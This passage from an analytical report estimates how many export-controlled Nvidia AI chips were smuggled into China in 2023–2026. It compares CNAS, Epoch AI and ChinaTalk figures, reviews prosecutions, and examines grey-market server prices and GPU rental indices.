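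The geometric midpoints of these ranges are about 75 vendors and 1,560 chips a year each, which gives 117,000 chips. CNAS's median of 140,000 is a little higher, partly because it allowed for another route, in which one to ten cloud companies in South-East Asia act as fronts, each ordering 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and sending 40% to 99% of them on to China. CNAS gave only a 20% chance that smugglers were using this route alongside the small vendors in 2024. If the allegations against Megaspeed are true, it came close to fitting this description.

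The sales figure is the weakest part of the method. CNAS calculated from press reports that the average vendor sold about 200 chips a year, the bottom of its range. At that rate, 75 vendors would have sold 15,000 chips, a ninth of the median estimate. CNAS assumed higher sales because reporters had also found single deals of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips. But CNAS notes that reporters are more likely to hear about large deals.

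The eight H100 networks that Allen described to Congress provide a partial check. Deals of $100 million each imply about 2,000 chips per network, somewhat above the middle of CNAS's range. But these networks were presumably among the largest sellers, so they are better evidence that there were a few big dealers than that a typical dealer sold 1,560 chips a year.

Epoch kept CNAS's ranges for 2024 and widened the range for the number of vendors to 20–200 for 2025, when reporters published fewer counts. It also allowed for higher sales per vendor between April and July 2025, to account for distributors as large as Gate of the Era. It assumed that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through dealers whom a reporter could find, and scaled up the estimate to include the rest. The resale-based estimate had a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

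Epoch combined the two sides by averaging their simulated totals, giving more weight to the diversion side. Both distributions have a long upper tail, so averaging them raises the median, which is why 660,000 is closer to the higher figure. Averaging also narrows the interval, which would be fully justified only if the errors on the two sides were independent, but Epoch acknowledges that some of the same chips probably appear in both.

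### Why the estimates differ

The newsletter ChinaTalk published its own count in April 2026, in *How Much Compute Does China Have?* The analyst Aqib Zakaria took CNAS's figure for 2024 and ran a similar simulation for 2025.

| | Chips, 2024 | Chips, 2025 | H100-equivalents, 2024 | H100-equivalents, 2025 | Total through 2025 (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 140,000 | – | 103,000 | – | – |
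| ChinaTalk | 140,000 | 216,000 | 140,000 | 312,000 | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 | 280,000 | 159,000 | 480,000 | 660,000 (290,000–1.6 million) |

The CNAS interval for 2024 runs from 20,000 to 800,000 chips, so all the medians for that year are compatible. The analysts disagree more about which chips were smuggled. Epoch calculated the 103,000 in the table from CNAS's assumption that about a third of the smuggled chips were A100s, each of which counts as 0.3 of an H100. ChinaTalk treated nearly all the smuggled chips as H100s or H200s, and Epoch put the share of Hopper chips at 83%. For 2025, Epoch's total is about 50% higher than ChinaTalk's. Somewhat more than half of that difference comes from a higher chip count, and the rest from a larger share of Blackwell chips.

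The three estimates do not independently confirm one another, because ChinaTalk started from CNAS's result, Epoch used CNAS's vendor ranges, and all three rely on a handful of the same newspaper investigations. They are also sensitive to single cases. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents after the Supermicro indictment.

Epoch estimates that smuggled chips make up about a third of the computing capacity inside China. This excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which ChinaTalk estimated at about a million H100-equivalents. Including them would reduce the smuggled share on Epoch's figures to under a quarter. On ChinaTalk's own figures, the smuggled share is 25% without the rented chips and 16% with them.

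A companion article in ChinaTalk estimated that China's AI companies would need 2.8 million H100-equivalents for the work they do, almost exactly Zakaria's total. This is a weak check on the smuggling estimate, because halving the smuggled quantity would lower the total by only 8%, far less than either method can detect.

### From dollars to chips

Indictments and newspapers often give a sum of money instead of a number of chips. To convert it, analysts divide by a price:

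number of chips = value of sales / price per chip

When the number of chips is estimated by dividing sales by price, both figures must come from the same market. Prosecutors usually value servers at what the American maker charged, while journalists in China see what the final buyer paid. Dividing Chinese sales by an American price therefore overstates the number of chips by the percentage premium that Chinese buyers pay.

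The Financial Times reported $1 billion of smuggled chip sales after the H20 ban. The number of chips this represents depends on which price is used, since an eight-B200 rack cost about $300,000 in America and about 50% more in China.

| $1 billion of sales | Price of eight chips | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| All B200s, American price | $300,000 | 26,700 | 61,000 |
| All B200s, 50% premium | $450,000 | 17,800 | 41,000 |
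| Epoch AI's count, 55% B200s | $333,000 on average | 24,000 | 44,000 |

Epoch's estimate of 24,000 chips falls between the two, but it is compatible with the 50% premium. At $450,000 a rack, the 13,200 B200s in Epoch's mix would have cost about $743 million. That leaves $257 million of the $1 billion for the 10,800 other chips, or about $190,000 for eight. An H100 or H200 server was worth $181,000 to $209,000 in July 2025 if it cost as much per H100-equivalent as a B200 rack, so the mix is plausible. At the American B200 price, the other chips would have cost $374,000 for eight, which is too much for an older generation. Epoch also counts a B200 as about 2.5 H100s, while the ratio of their peak 8-bit rates is 2.3, so its total of 44,000 H100-equivalents should be nearer 41,000.

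The Financial Times's figure of "at least $1 billion" was probably well below the real total. The $510 million worth of servers in the Supermicro indictment went to China between late April and mid-May 2025, according to Diario TI's *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China*. At a 50% premium, Chinese buyers would have paid about $765 million for them. One alleged scheme would thus have delivered, in about three weeks, three quarters of what the Financial Times documented in three months. Some servers may be counted in both figures, since the newspaper found many Supermicro machines on sale.

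Cases that give both a value and a quantity can also be used to check prices. Epoch's list includes three large deals that brokers described to reporters: 2,400 chips for $120 million, about 2,000 for $103 million, and 4,800 for $230 million. These prices equal $383,000 to $412,000 for eight H100-class chips, close to the $373,000 to $387,000 that dealers on the mainland were quoting in April 2024, which makes those quotes more credible.

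According to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026), an indictment that prosecutors filed in late September 2026 cites a purchase order to an American manufacturer for 27 H100 servers at about $7.6 million. That is $281,000 a server, in line with Nvidia's official price of $280,000 to $300,000. The three brokers' deals were 36% to 46% above the purchase order's price. CNAS wrote in 2025 that smuggled chips were not substantially more expensive than chips bought legally in America. That is hard to reconcile with these deals, but it fits the 6% to 13% premium of late 2024.

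### Volume beside price

The estimates can now be set beside the price gaps. The table uses H100 servers for 2023 and 2024 and Blackwell servers for 2025.

| Year | Chips smuggled | Price gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | hundreds to low thousands | 48–59% at the peak, after October |
| 2024 | 140,000–169,000 | 24–38% in April, 6–13% in November |
| 2025 | 216,000–280,000 | about 85% in May, 50% in July, 13% late in the year |

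The volume of smuggled chips rose while the price gap narrowed, which indicates that supply became easier. The evidence is strongest for the change from 2023 to 2024. The low end of CNAS's range for 2024, 20,000 chips, is several times the number it had thought likely for 2023, and the price of an H100 server fell by more than a quarter during 2024. CNAS had forecast in October 2023 that a determined effort could bring in thousands to tens of thousands of chips a year, so smugglers probably exceeded its forecast.

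Cheaper smuggling routes would explain this. Small traders in Shenzhen were selling surplus cards in 2023, but by 2025 most of the known smuggled volume came from companies abroad that allegedly ordered servers by the thousand. Grunewald and Aird had expected large front companies to cost much less per chip than small shell companies. The large fronts could also meet growing demand without prices rising much.

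In May 2025 the price gap was wide even though volumes were probably high, most likely because traders were still catching up with demand. By July the price was falling. A distributor quoted in the Financial Times investigation *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls* compared the trade to a seafood market and said there was no shortage.

The increase from 2024 to 2025 is less certain than it looks in the table. Epoch's intervals for the two years overlap widely, and both Epoch and ChinaTalk assumed in their models that the H20 ban increased smuggling. The Supermicro case supports that assumption, but it is only one case. The narrow gap late in 2025 may also be partly due to Beijing's campaign against foreign chips.

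### New cases and the lack of a count for 2026

Epoch's estimate ends in December 2025, but some of the cases that have emerged since concern earlier years. On 1 October 2026 US authorities arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a Californian company, accusing him of smuggling servers worth more than $300 million, according to the Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). The indictment, which no court has yet tested, alleges that the servers went through Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024. The company received more than $176 million from two Malaysian firms in the first ten months of 2024.

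At the $35,200 per chip implied by the purchase order, $300 million would buy about 8,500 H100s. The indictment also covers A100s, which were cheaper, so the number of chips may be higher and the computing capacity lower. Adding this case to Epoch's list, which does not include it, would raise the total of the ten smaller cases by about 30%, but 8,500 chips is only 5% of the 169,000 Epoch estimated for 2024. The case gives little reason to raise that estimate, because Epoch already assumed that most smuggling was undiscovered.

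Taiwanese prosecutors accuse nine people of arranging the export of 130 B300 servers, of which 74 reached China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause*. Police found the scheme during a drug investigation. Losing 43% of the servers would almost double the price a smuggler needs to charge for the rest, but police broke up this scheme, so its losses are a poor guide to the average. Epoch's list leaves out known failed attempts, and no one has published an estimate of the share of all shipments lost.

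Public trade records capture very little of the smuggling. The American non-profit C4ADS found 50 diverted shipments worth $13.4 million up to 2025, along with 56 restricted chips that Chinese universities and research institutes bought for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* notes that C4ADS counted only chips that the records mention explicitly. Smugglers told reporters that they relabelled shipments as tea or toys, so a low count is expected. The shipments are worth less than 3% of the $510 million alleged in the Supermicro case. The university and institute purchases averaged about $30,000 a chip, but calculating a premium would require knowing which models they bought.

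SemiAnalysis gave a much larger total in November 2026, more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware in China, excluding the H20 and H800. Tom's Hardware divided this by the power rating of the chip alone to get 1.5 million B200s or 2.1 million H200s. But servers also use power for processors, memory and fans. Nvidia rates its eight-B200 server at about 14.3 kilowatts and its eight-H200 server at 10.2 kilowatts. If SemiAnalysis measured whole servers, 1.5 gigawatts is about 840,000 B200s or 1.2 million H200s, which is equivalent to 1.2 to 1.9 million H100s.

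SemiAnalysis's figure is two to three times Epoch's median, though it includes most of 2026. Either smugglers brought in at least about as much in those months as in all earlier years, or Epoch's detection rate is too high. SemiAnalysis did not publish a breakdown by year or by chip, so its figure doesn't show which is true.

Other large figures from that month need more care. One report stated that a Megaspeed executive had smuggled $7.5 billion worth of hardware, around 240,000 GPUs. According to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, $7.5 billion is the value of all the hardware the company has reportedly bought. Part of that hardware is in Malaysian data centres, and US authorities are still investigating the company. Fernholz's *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China's most powerful AI models* attributes to Epoch an estimate of about two million chips smuggled in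 2024 and 2025, but Epoch's April report gives a median of 466,000 and an upper limit of 1.1 million.

For 2026 there is an assumption but no count. Expansión's *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500 mdd* (2026) reports that the Institute for Progress assumed smugglers would take about 276,000 chips, or 4% of what American firms planned to produce. This is almost the same as Epoch's figure for 2025, so it amounts to assuming that smuggling continued at about the same rate. Epoch suggested in April that the break-up of several large operations might have reduced smuggling. If it did, prices in China should have risen faster than prices elsewhere in the first half of 2026.

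## December 2025 to June 2026: prosecutions and dearer old chips

Chinese prices rose faster than American ones in the first half of 2026. An eight-B300 server cost about 4 million yuan ($565,000) in China late in 2025 and more than 8 million ($1.18 million) by June. Servers with A100s, a chip from 2020, became up to three times as expensive. Earlier price jumps had followed new bans, but in these months Washington banned no more Nvidia chips and approved the H200 for sale to China. The closest it came to a new restriction was Commerce Department guidance that sales to the overseas units of Chinese companies also need a licence, which Thubron describes as a clarification in *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million*. The larger change was in enforcement by the United States, Taiwan and Malaysia, and by China at its own border.

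### The Supermicro charges

On 19 March 2026 a New York court unsealed an indictment filed two days earlier, according to Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). The indictment charges Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Supermicro, Ruei-Tsang Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun, a broker. Fortune (2026) reports that the allegedly diverted servers held H200 and B200 chips and that prosecutors have not accused Supermicro itself.

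The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes the alleged scheme. The South-East Asian company that ordered the $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 claimed they were for its own use. Many were assembled in the United States and shipped through Supermicro's facilities in Taiwan. The buyer then had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes and send them to China. When Supermicro audited the buyer in August 2025, the defendants set out thousands of dummy servers. Before a later Commerce Department inspection, Sun and another broker used a hair dryer to remove labels and serial-number stickers and put them on the dummies. The most serious charge carries up to 20 years in prison.

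Losing this route could have raised prices noticeably, but probably not by as much as they rose. At $300,000 a server, $2.5 billion buys about 67,000 chips. If all of them went to China, they were 15% of the 449,000 chips that Epoch AI estimates were smuggled in over those two years. If nobody replaced them, the price would rise by about 38% at a demand elasticity of 0.5 and by 17% at an elasticity of 1. A larger rise would need another cause, such as fear among other traders.

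The alleged orders also ended in 2025, when a B300 server cost only about 13% more in China than in America. So if the case raised prices in 2026, it did so mostly by causing fear or leading suppliers to check their customers more closely. Four industry sources told Reuters, in a report carried by The Standard, that the scarcity followed the March prosecution. Traders told the Financial Times that the disruption began earlier, in late 2025, when American investigators stepped up their work.

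Two smaller American cases are consistent with this. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* announced charges against four people living in the United States. The department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* describes a March 2026 case in which prosecutors accused three more people of seeking millions of dollars' worth of chips to ship through Thailand. Neither case involved enough chips to affect supply directly.

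### Taiwan and Malaysia

On 21 May Taiwanese prosecutors had three men detained for allegedly forging documents to smuggle Supermicro servers to Hong Kong. Focus Taiwan's *Three detained over alleged smuggling of Nvidia chips to Hong Kong* reports that more than ten servers had got through and that investigators seized another 50. In August the same prosecutors' office charged nine people accused of arranging the export of 130 B300 servers, including a manager at Nvidia who had allegedly authorised the servers' release. According to the Associated Press's *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026), 74 of the servers reached China, 50 of them through Indonesia, eight through Japan and Hong Kong, and 16 directly from Taiwan.

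Seventy-four servers hold 592 chips, a tiny share of the hundreds of thousands that analysts think smugglers bring in each year. The arrests probably mattered more as a warning to staff at Nvidia and its partners, whose approval a smuggler needs. Prosecutors noted that any order for more than eight high-end servers requires an on-site check of the customer.

Malaysian customs officers found 72 servers at Kuala Lumpur airport on 5 June, declared as "computer components" and bound for another Asian country. The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* puts their value at 52.9 million ringgit (about $13 million), or roughly $180,000 a server. That is too little for new Blackwell machines, unless the shipper understated the value.

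Neither the Taiwanese detentions nor the Malaysian seizure can explain the first part of the price rise, because Reuters had already reported a price of 7 million yuan for a B300 server on 30 April. Malaysia announced the seizure only on 26 June, after the Financial Times had published its figures. Malaysian police began investigating chip diversion in April 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia probing alleged Nvidia AI chip diversion since April 2025* (2026). The investigation evidently did little to deter anyone, since the Supermicro defendants allegedly began their busiest three weeks that same month and the price gap narrowed over the rest of the year.

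### What traders were asking

Most of the price evidence comes from Reuters' April report and from interviews with chip traders that the Financial Times published in June. The Taiwanese news site UDN gives the fullest account of the Financial Times report in *美管制難擋中企強勁需求 輝達AI晶片黑市價翻倍*. The Shanghai price-reporting firm SMM compiled an H200 price range from Chinese media in *H200 Spot "Cleared by the Hour"*.

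| Product | Late 2025 or early 2026 | April to June 2026 | Rise in yuan | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 server | 200,000 yuan ($28,000) | up to 600,000 yuan ($88,000) | up to 200% | UDN |
| H200 server | 2.1–2.2 million yuan ($297,000–311,000) | 4.8–5 million yuan ($700,000–730,000) | 118–138% | SMM |
| B300 server, April | 4 million yuan ($565,000) | 7 million yuan ($1.02 million) | 75% | The Standard |
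| B300 server, June | 4 million yuan ($565,000) | over 8 million yuan ($1.18 million) | over 100% | UDN |
| RTX 6000 Pro card | 50,000 yuan ($7,200) | up to 130,000 yuan ($19,000) | up to 160% | UDN |

The RTX 6000 Pro is a Blackwell workstation card that start-ups use to run language models, and exporting it to China without a licence is also illegal. Press conversions of these prices differ widely. Tom's Hardware, for example, converts the same 600,000 yuan to $82,000 in one paragraph and $67,000 in another.

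The B300 prices are fairly reliable, because two news organisations that spoke to different traders reported the same starting price and compatible later ones. The A100 and RTX 6000 Pro figures are weaker, because each compares a typical earlier price with the highest later one, which exaggerates the rise.

In January 2026, resellers were asking about 2.3 million yuan ($330,000) for a server with eight H200s, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies reportedly considering sourcing H200 chips from the black market*. That was 50% above Nvidia's official price for China, which was therefore about 1.5 million yuan ($220,000). This widely repeated premium is much smaller when measured against prices outside China. In December 2024, Tom's Hardware thought a fully equipped H200 server there probably cost more than $300,000, which would make the January premium at most 10%. The chip was a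 year older by January, so the true gap was probably between 10% and 50%. The January asking price was also still close to the late 2025 price, and most of the H200's rise came later, in the spring.

### China against the United States

Reuters gave both American and Chinese prices for the B300. The American price rose 10%, from about $500,000 late in 2025 to about $550,000 in April, while the Chinese price rose 75% in yuan. The Chinese price therefore rose 59% relative to the American one, or about 64% in dollars, because the yuan strengthened by about 3% over those months. It went from 13% above the American price to about 85% above it.

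If handling costs $50,000 a server, a smuggler who buys at $550,000 and sells at $1.02 million breaks even when he loses 41% of his shipments and faces no other penalty. If he loses only 10%, he has about $320,000 a server left to cover expected penalties and profit. The difference between the two prices grew from $65,000 late in 2025 to $470,000 four or five months later. If smuggling costs alone drove the increase, evading the controls became about seven times as expensive.

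The American figure may understate how scarce the servers were. Nvidia and its partners do not usually raise prices enough to end a shortage, so customers wait. In April SemiAnalysis reported that deliveries for new Blackwell installations were stretching into June and July, and that customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. In 2023 buyers who didn't want to wait paid 21% to 55% more for a second-hand H100. If American buyers of B300s had begun paying a similar markup by April, the relative rise in China would shrink from 59% to between 3% and 31%.

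No report describes such a markup on B300 servers, but rental prices suggest that American demand grew more than a 10% price increase implies. In May, *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) showed that posted rates for the newest chips had roughly doubled in a year. The 59% is therefore better read as an upper estimate of what was specific to China.

The size of the June premium also depends on which American price is used. The Financial Times put the American price of Nvidia's own-brand B300 server, the DGX, at about $400,000, well below Reuters' figure. A price of 8 million yuan is about 195% above the Financial Times' figure and 114% above Reuters'. The gap had widened since April on either measure.

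### Why A100 servers tripled

The A100's price rose the most, but it is the least useful evidence about smuggling. Most A100s in China arrived lawfully before October 2022, and few traders would now risk prison to bring in a six-year-old chip, so the price mainly reflects scarcity. One trader told the Financial Times that A100s sold almost as soon as he listed them, because companies had no choice but to buy old stock.

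The doubling in the price of B300 servers could by itself have doubled the A100's price, which leaves a further rise of 50% to explain. Limited budgets may account for part of it, since a start-up that can't afford 8 million yuan for a B300 server may still afford 600,000 for an A100 server. The A100 was also cheap to begin with, at about 79,000 yuan per H100-equivalent in late 2025, against 220,000 for a B300. Even after its price tripled, it cost 238,000, against 440,000 for a B300, although it uses far more electricity for the same work.

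The starting price in China, $28,000 for a whole A100 server, was probably below the world price. Late in 2025 the median American cloud rent for an A100 server was $11 an hour, so $28,000 was less than four months' rent. Few American owners would have sold at that price, even allowing for idle time and small providers' lower rates. If the A100 was indeed cheaper in China, some of the tripling only closed that gap, and only the rest could be a premium. At $88,000, the server cost about eleven months of American rent, and the price per chip, 75,000 yuan ($11,000), was close to what A100s had cost new.

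The test used for the B300 would require the resale price of an A100 server in the United States in late 2025 and in June 2026, but the Financial Times' traders gave only Chinese prices. If the American price doubled over that period, the rise in China relative to the United States would be 50%. If it stayed the same, the relative rise would be the full 200%. American rents are the next best guide, but the evidence on them conflicts. Sarı found that posted A100 rates had stayed in a narrow band, while the Singaporean bank UOB wrote in *Compute is revenue* (2026) that rents for A100s and H100s were rising. Neither described anything close to a doubling, so the relative rise was probably well above 50%.

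The two prices are also comparable only if they are for the same machine. The A100 comes in two memory sizes, and servers vary in how much ordinary memory and how many fast network cards they include. SMM's *A100 80G used complete system quoted at 1.16 million* shows how much the equipment matters. In October 2026 a complete used server, with a terabyte of memory and two network cards, was on offer for 290,000 yuan more than sellers had asked in September for the bare eight-chip module. That difference is more than the reported price of an entire A100 server a year earlier. If the traders had a stripped-down machine in mind in 2025 and a full one in 2026, some of the tripling is due to the extra equipment.

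### The H200s that Beijing stopped

In December 2025 Washington approved exports to China of Nvidia's H200, which would have relieved much of this shortage. Chinese companies had reportedly ordered about two million H200s by January 2026, but The Next Web's *Nvidia's H200 finally reaches Chinese buyers, though maybe not mainland China* reports that Chinese customs blocked the chips that month. Two weeks later Beijing conditionally cleared ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to buy more than 400,000. In May the US Commerce Department licensed about ten Chinese firms to buy up to 75,000 chips each, but Nvidia had still not shipped any.

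Even a small part of that demand could have overwhelmed the grey market. The two million orders were surely inflated, but if one in twenty had led to an attempt to buy a smuggled chip, buyers would have sought 100,000 of them, more than a third of the number Epoch AI thinks smugglers brought in during 2025. Reuters' sources said that uncertainty over the H200 had helped push up the price of the B300.

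Chinese officials also made smuggling harder. According to UDN, traders said that H200s used to be relatively plentiful in China and that buyers could still get them by completing the purchase in Hong Kong and arranging informal transport. Some hid the chips inside servers that China allowed in. But the traders said that nobody dared do this on a large scale, because Chinese officials were harder to evade than American ones. In May, the Financial Times had reported that Beijing had banned a gaming chip that Nvidia made for China, one of the cards that start-ups convert for AI work.

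All of this raises prices just as an American crackdown does, so the relative rise of 59% reflects both American and Chinese enforcement. The customs block seems to have had little effect at first, since H200 servers sold in January for only 5% to 10% more than at their low point in late 2025. Buyers may still have expected Beijing to relent. That hope had faded by spring, just as the Supermicro charges became public, so the timing cannot show how much each contributed to the rise.

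### Demand and memory

Chinese companies were also using much more computing power. Morgan Stanley estimates, according to Reuters, that Chinese models' share of the world's token usage (tokens are the short pieces of text that a model processes) rose from 5% in March 2025 to 32% a year later. Reuters calls this a near tripling, but the percentages imply a more than sixfold rise, so the size of the increase is uncertain. The developers MiniMax and Zhipu and Alibaba's Qwen each reported usage in February and March of up to six or seven times the December level.

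Computing that used no smuggled hardware also became more expensive. In March Alibaba Cloud announced increases of 5% to 34% for AI chip services, including those that run on its own Zhenwu chip, and Tencent Cloud followed in April with 5%, according to TrendForce. Some of these customers may have switched from Nvidia, but the increases show that the shortage extended beyond the grey market. Huawei could not fill the gap. It launched its Ascend 950PR in March, but Tom's Hardware reports that output was limited and that its software was well behind Nvidia's. When substitutes are this weak, a small loss of supply can raise prices a lot.

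Memory is the least important of the competing explanations for higher Blackwell server prices. A worldwide shortage made memory chips more expensive, and one seller told the Financial Times that rising prices for everything had led many customers to cut back. But American servers contain the same memory and rose in price by only 10%, though American list prices may have lagged. Memory probably matters more for old A100 servers, where ordinary memory is a large part of the value, and for the RTX 6000 Pro, whose product line was in short supply everywhere. IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* reports that customers were waiting three to seven months for such cards by early 2026.

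### Enforcement or demand

Many traders attributed the high prices to the crackdown. One who supplies large data centres told the Financial Times that the loopholes had narrowed and that the trade was becoming riskier for middlemen. Il Sole 24 Ore's *In China, Nvidia chips are selling at record prices* takes this remark as a sign that the American restrictions had become harder to evade. The news site Semafor also read the B300's price as evidence of the toll on China's technology industry, though it added that some of the largest firms were rushing to buy Huawei chips. Traders have a reason to blame the authorities for high prices, since they would otherwise have to admit to large margins.

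The price increases may reflect rising demand rather than enforcement. Reuters' sources said prices had been climbing since early in the year, before the charges, though they rose sharply afterwards. Rents were also rising outside China. In a boom, prices can double even if the same number of chips arrives, in which case enforcement would have done no more than stop smuggling from growing.

The best evidence against the demand explanation is what happened after the H20 ban. Traders brought in more B200 racks, and the premium fell from about 85% in May 2025 to about 50% by July. In April 2026 the premium on B300 servers was again about 85%, which should have attracted traders just as strongly, but by June it had risen to at least 114%. Demand can explain why the price jumped, but not why traders failed to bring it down again. Something was making that harder, and the obvious candidates are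 the American prosecutions and the Chinese customs checks.

However, two months is a short time for new routes to appear. After past crackdowns on illegal drugs, prices often took a year or more to come down. The B300's price had not fallen by late November, when *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) reported offers as high as $3.4 million, though the rules had also changed by then.

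### Rents catch up

Renting GPUs was also no longer cheaper in China than in America. In June the Financial Times compared prices on the main cloud and GPU-rental platforms in both countries and found that Chinese rents matched American ones, and were sometimes higher for Blackwell chips. Two years earlier, small Chinese providers charged 40% less for A100 servers than their American counterparts.

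To go from a 40% discount to parity, Chinese rents would have to rise by two thirds relative to American rents. The real change was probably smaller, because the 2024 discount appeared only among small providers. A survey of the main platforms that year would have shown a smaller discount.

The single Chinese rent that Reuters reported is consistent with rents being equal in China and America. Companies priced out of buying a B300 server were paying up to 190,000 yuan a month to rent one on a one-year contract, or about $4.75 per chip per hour. The median American cloud rent was $5.16 in late 2025. One-year contracts normally come with a discount, so the two rents are close.

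That rent brings in 2.28 million yuan a year, or about 2.13 million after running costs. With the same 10% interest and 30% yearly loss of value as in the earlier rent example, that income justifies a purchase price of about 5.3 million yuan. Anyone who paid 7 million must have expected the server to hold its value better than usual, or rents to keep rising. Some of the price increase in the spring of 2026 therefore came from buyers betting that the shortage would last. Reuters' sources also said that many large Chinese technology companies kept Nvidia hardware off their own books for fear of American sanctions, so these buyers were often smaller operators.

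## July to October 2026: rental indices and a worldwide rise

The Financial Times' June comparison of Chinese and American rents covered a single point in time. Since 3 July 2026, SMM has published Chinese rents every working day, and several firms publish similar figures for the American or world market. Rents for older chips rose almost everywhere in 2026. Anyone judging the controls from rents has to subtract that worldwide rise, but its size depends on the index.

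### Listings, deals and surveys

Advertised prices are the easiest to collect. In May 2025 the New York start-up Silicon Data launched a daily H100 index based on 3.5 million prices from rental platforms (Silicon Data, 2025). It now also covers the A100 and B200, and uses about 100 sources, according to Newcomer's *Compute Crunch?*. Silicon Data adjusts the prices for the links between chips, cluster size, location and differences in machine performance. Some adjustment is necessary because clusters of identical chips can do different amounts of work (The Next Web, *AI compute becomes a tradable commodity on 5 October*).

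*CF H100 Neo-Cloud GPU Compute Index* (2026), a draft that the London firm CF Benchmarks has not approved for use, describes an hourly average of on-demand H100 prices from 15 providers, with no provider weighted above 25%. To exclude outliers, the index would drop any provider whose average price had moved by more than 33% since the last accepted price or was more than 60% away from the median. A provider could return once its price was within 30% of the median.

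These rules remove typing errors, but they can also delay real increases. Suppose most providers charge $2.50 and one raises its price to $3.50. That is a 40% jump, so the index excludes that provider until the median reaches about $2.70. On-demand prices often move like this. According to SemiAnalysis, providers leave them unchanged for long periods, then change them abruptly when their machines are too empty or completely full.

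Advertised prices also leave out most of the market, because most rentals run for six months or longer at privately negotiated prices. SemiAnalysis therefore surveys more than 100 providers, customers and brokers every month and publishes the middle half of the rents they report for one-year H100 contracts. It checks these rents against transactions, some of which it arranged itself.

SemiAnalysis also has an hourly index, described in its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. It combines posted prices from many providers, gives the big general cloud companies more weight than GPU specialists, and for the H100 also blends in the survey results.

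Ornn, another American start-up, bases its index only on completed deals, according to Chowdhry's *Intercontinental Exchange and Ornn Launching Suite Of GPU Compute Futures Contracts* (2026). BriefGlance's *Ornn AI Brings GPU Pricing to Bloomberg, Taming the Compute Market* adds that these are negotiated deals between data centres and customers. This excludes prices nobody pays. But unlike Silicon Data, Ornn also earns money by matching customers with GPU capacity, so it is not a neutral observer.

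S&P Global Energy, which publishes commodity prices under the Platts name, has added daily US rental prices for the H100, H200, B200 and B300, both on demand and for capacity that the provider can interrupt. It announced them shortly before its first weekly report on 4 December 2026, too late to help track prices over the summer.

### How SMM collects Chinese rents

SMM's main figures are monthly rents for a whole eight-chip server. Each trading day it publishes a low, an average and a high for 19 combinations of model and region. The rents include 13% value-added tax and cover electricity for the GPUs and a basic internet connection, but not hosting or maintenance. SMM gives similar terms for its composite index, with a minimum lease of one month.

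It is unclear how much of this comes from actual deals. When SMM launched its cloud series, it said one of them drew on transactions as well as public listings, but it called the figures listing prices in a note to the same announcement. Yicai Global's *Shanghai Metals Market Launches Computing Power Rental Price Index* (2026) reports that the averages are weighted by volume. Yet in SMM's *Indexes Edge Up for Two Cards; H200 Rental at 98,000*, from late September, every average is exactly halfway between the low and the high. For example, the H100 had a low of 78,000 yuan, a high of 87,000 and an average of 82,500.

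This kind of average changes whenever the highest or lowest price does. On 9 October SMM reported a single H100 server in north-west China offered at 87,000 yuan a month. The next day it raised the high for western China from 84,000 to 87,000, which lifted the average by 1,500 yuan, according to SMM's *A100 prices in the Yangtze River Delta catch up*. A 10% change over several months is therefore better evidence of a real change in rents than an ordinary week's movement, which means little.

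The composite index is harder still to interpret. SMM converts each model into H100-equivalents and publishes one price per chip per hour. On 13 October the composite was 18.27 yuan, while an actual H100 rented for 14.32. The difference probably comes from older and smaller chips, which can cost more per H100-equivalent. The A100, for example, rented that day for about 20 yuan per H100-equivalent when converted by peak 8-bit rate.

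The composite then fell 6.8% between 14 and 16 October, as SMM's *H200 near-spot leased at 127,000, H100 five-year closed listing at 82,000* reports, while none of the 19 monthly rents changed. The fall must have come from the weights, the conversion or other inputs, so the rents of individual models are a better guide to the market than the composite.

In September SMM added GPU rents for Singapore, Malaysia and Indonesia, quoted in dollars. SMM calls the region the first stop for Chinese companies expanding abroad, so these rents partly reflect Chinese demand.

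### Six prices for one chip

| Series | What it collects | H100 rent per chip-hour | Date (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis, composite | posted prices and survey | $2.80 | March |
| SemiAnalysis, one-year contracts | monthly survey | $2.10–2.70 | April |
| Silicon Data | platform prices | nearly $3 | early August |
| EconoTimes, transactions | completed rentals from GPU specialists | $2.74 | 16 October |
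| EconoTimes, advertised | 36 listings from 34 providers | $3.53 (median) | 12–18 October |
| SMM | Chinese monthly rents, tax included | 14.32 yuan ($2.11) | October |

The two October figures for the world market come from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The median advertised price was 29% above the transaction index. EconoTimes warns against comparing them directly, since they cover different providers and slightly different days. The transaction index also gives busy rentals more weight, so large customers pull it down, while the median counts small and large providers equally. An analyst who compared a Chinese price with the advertised median would still find a discount about 15 percentage points larger than one who used the transaction index.

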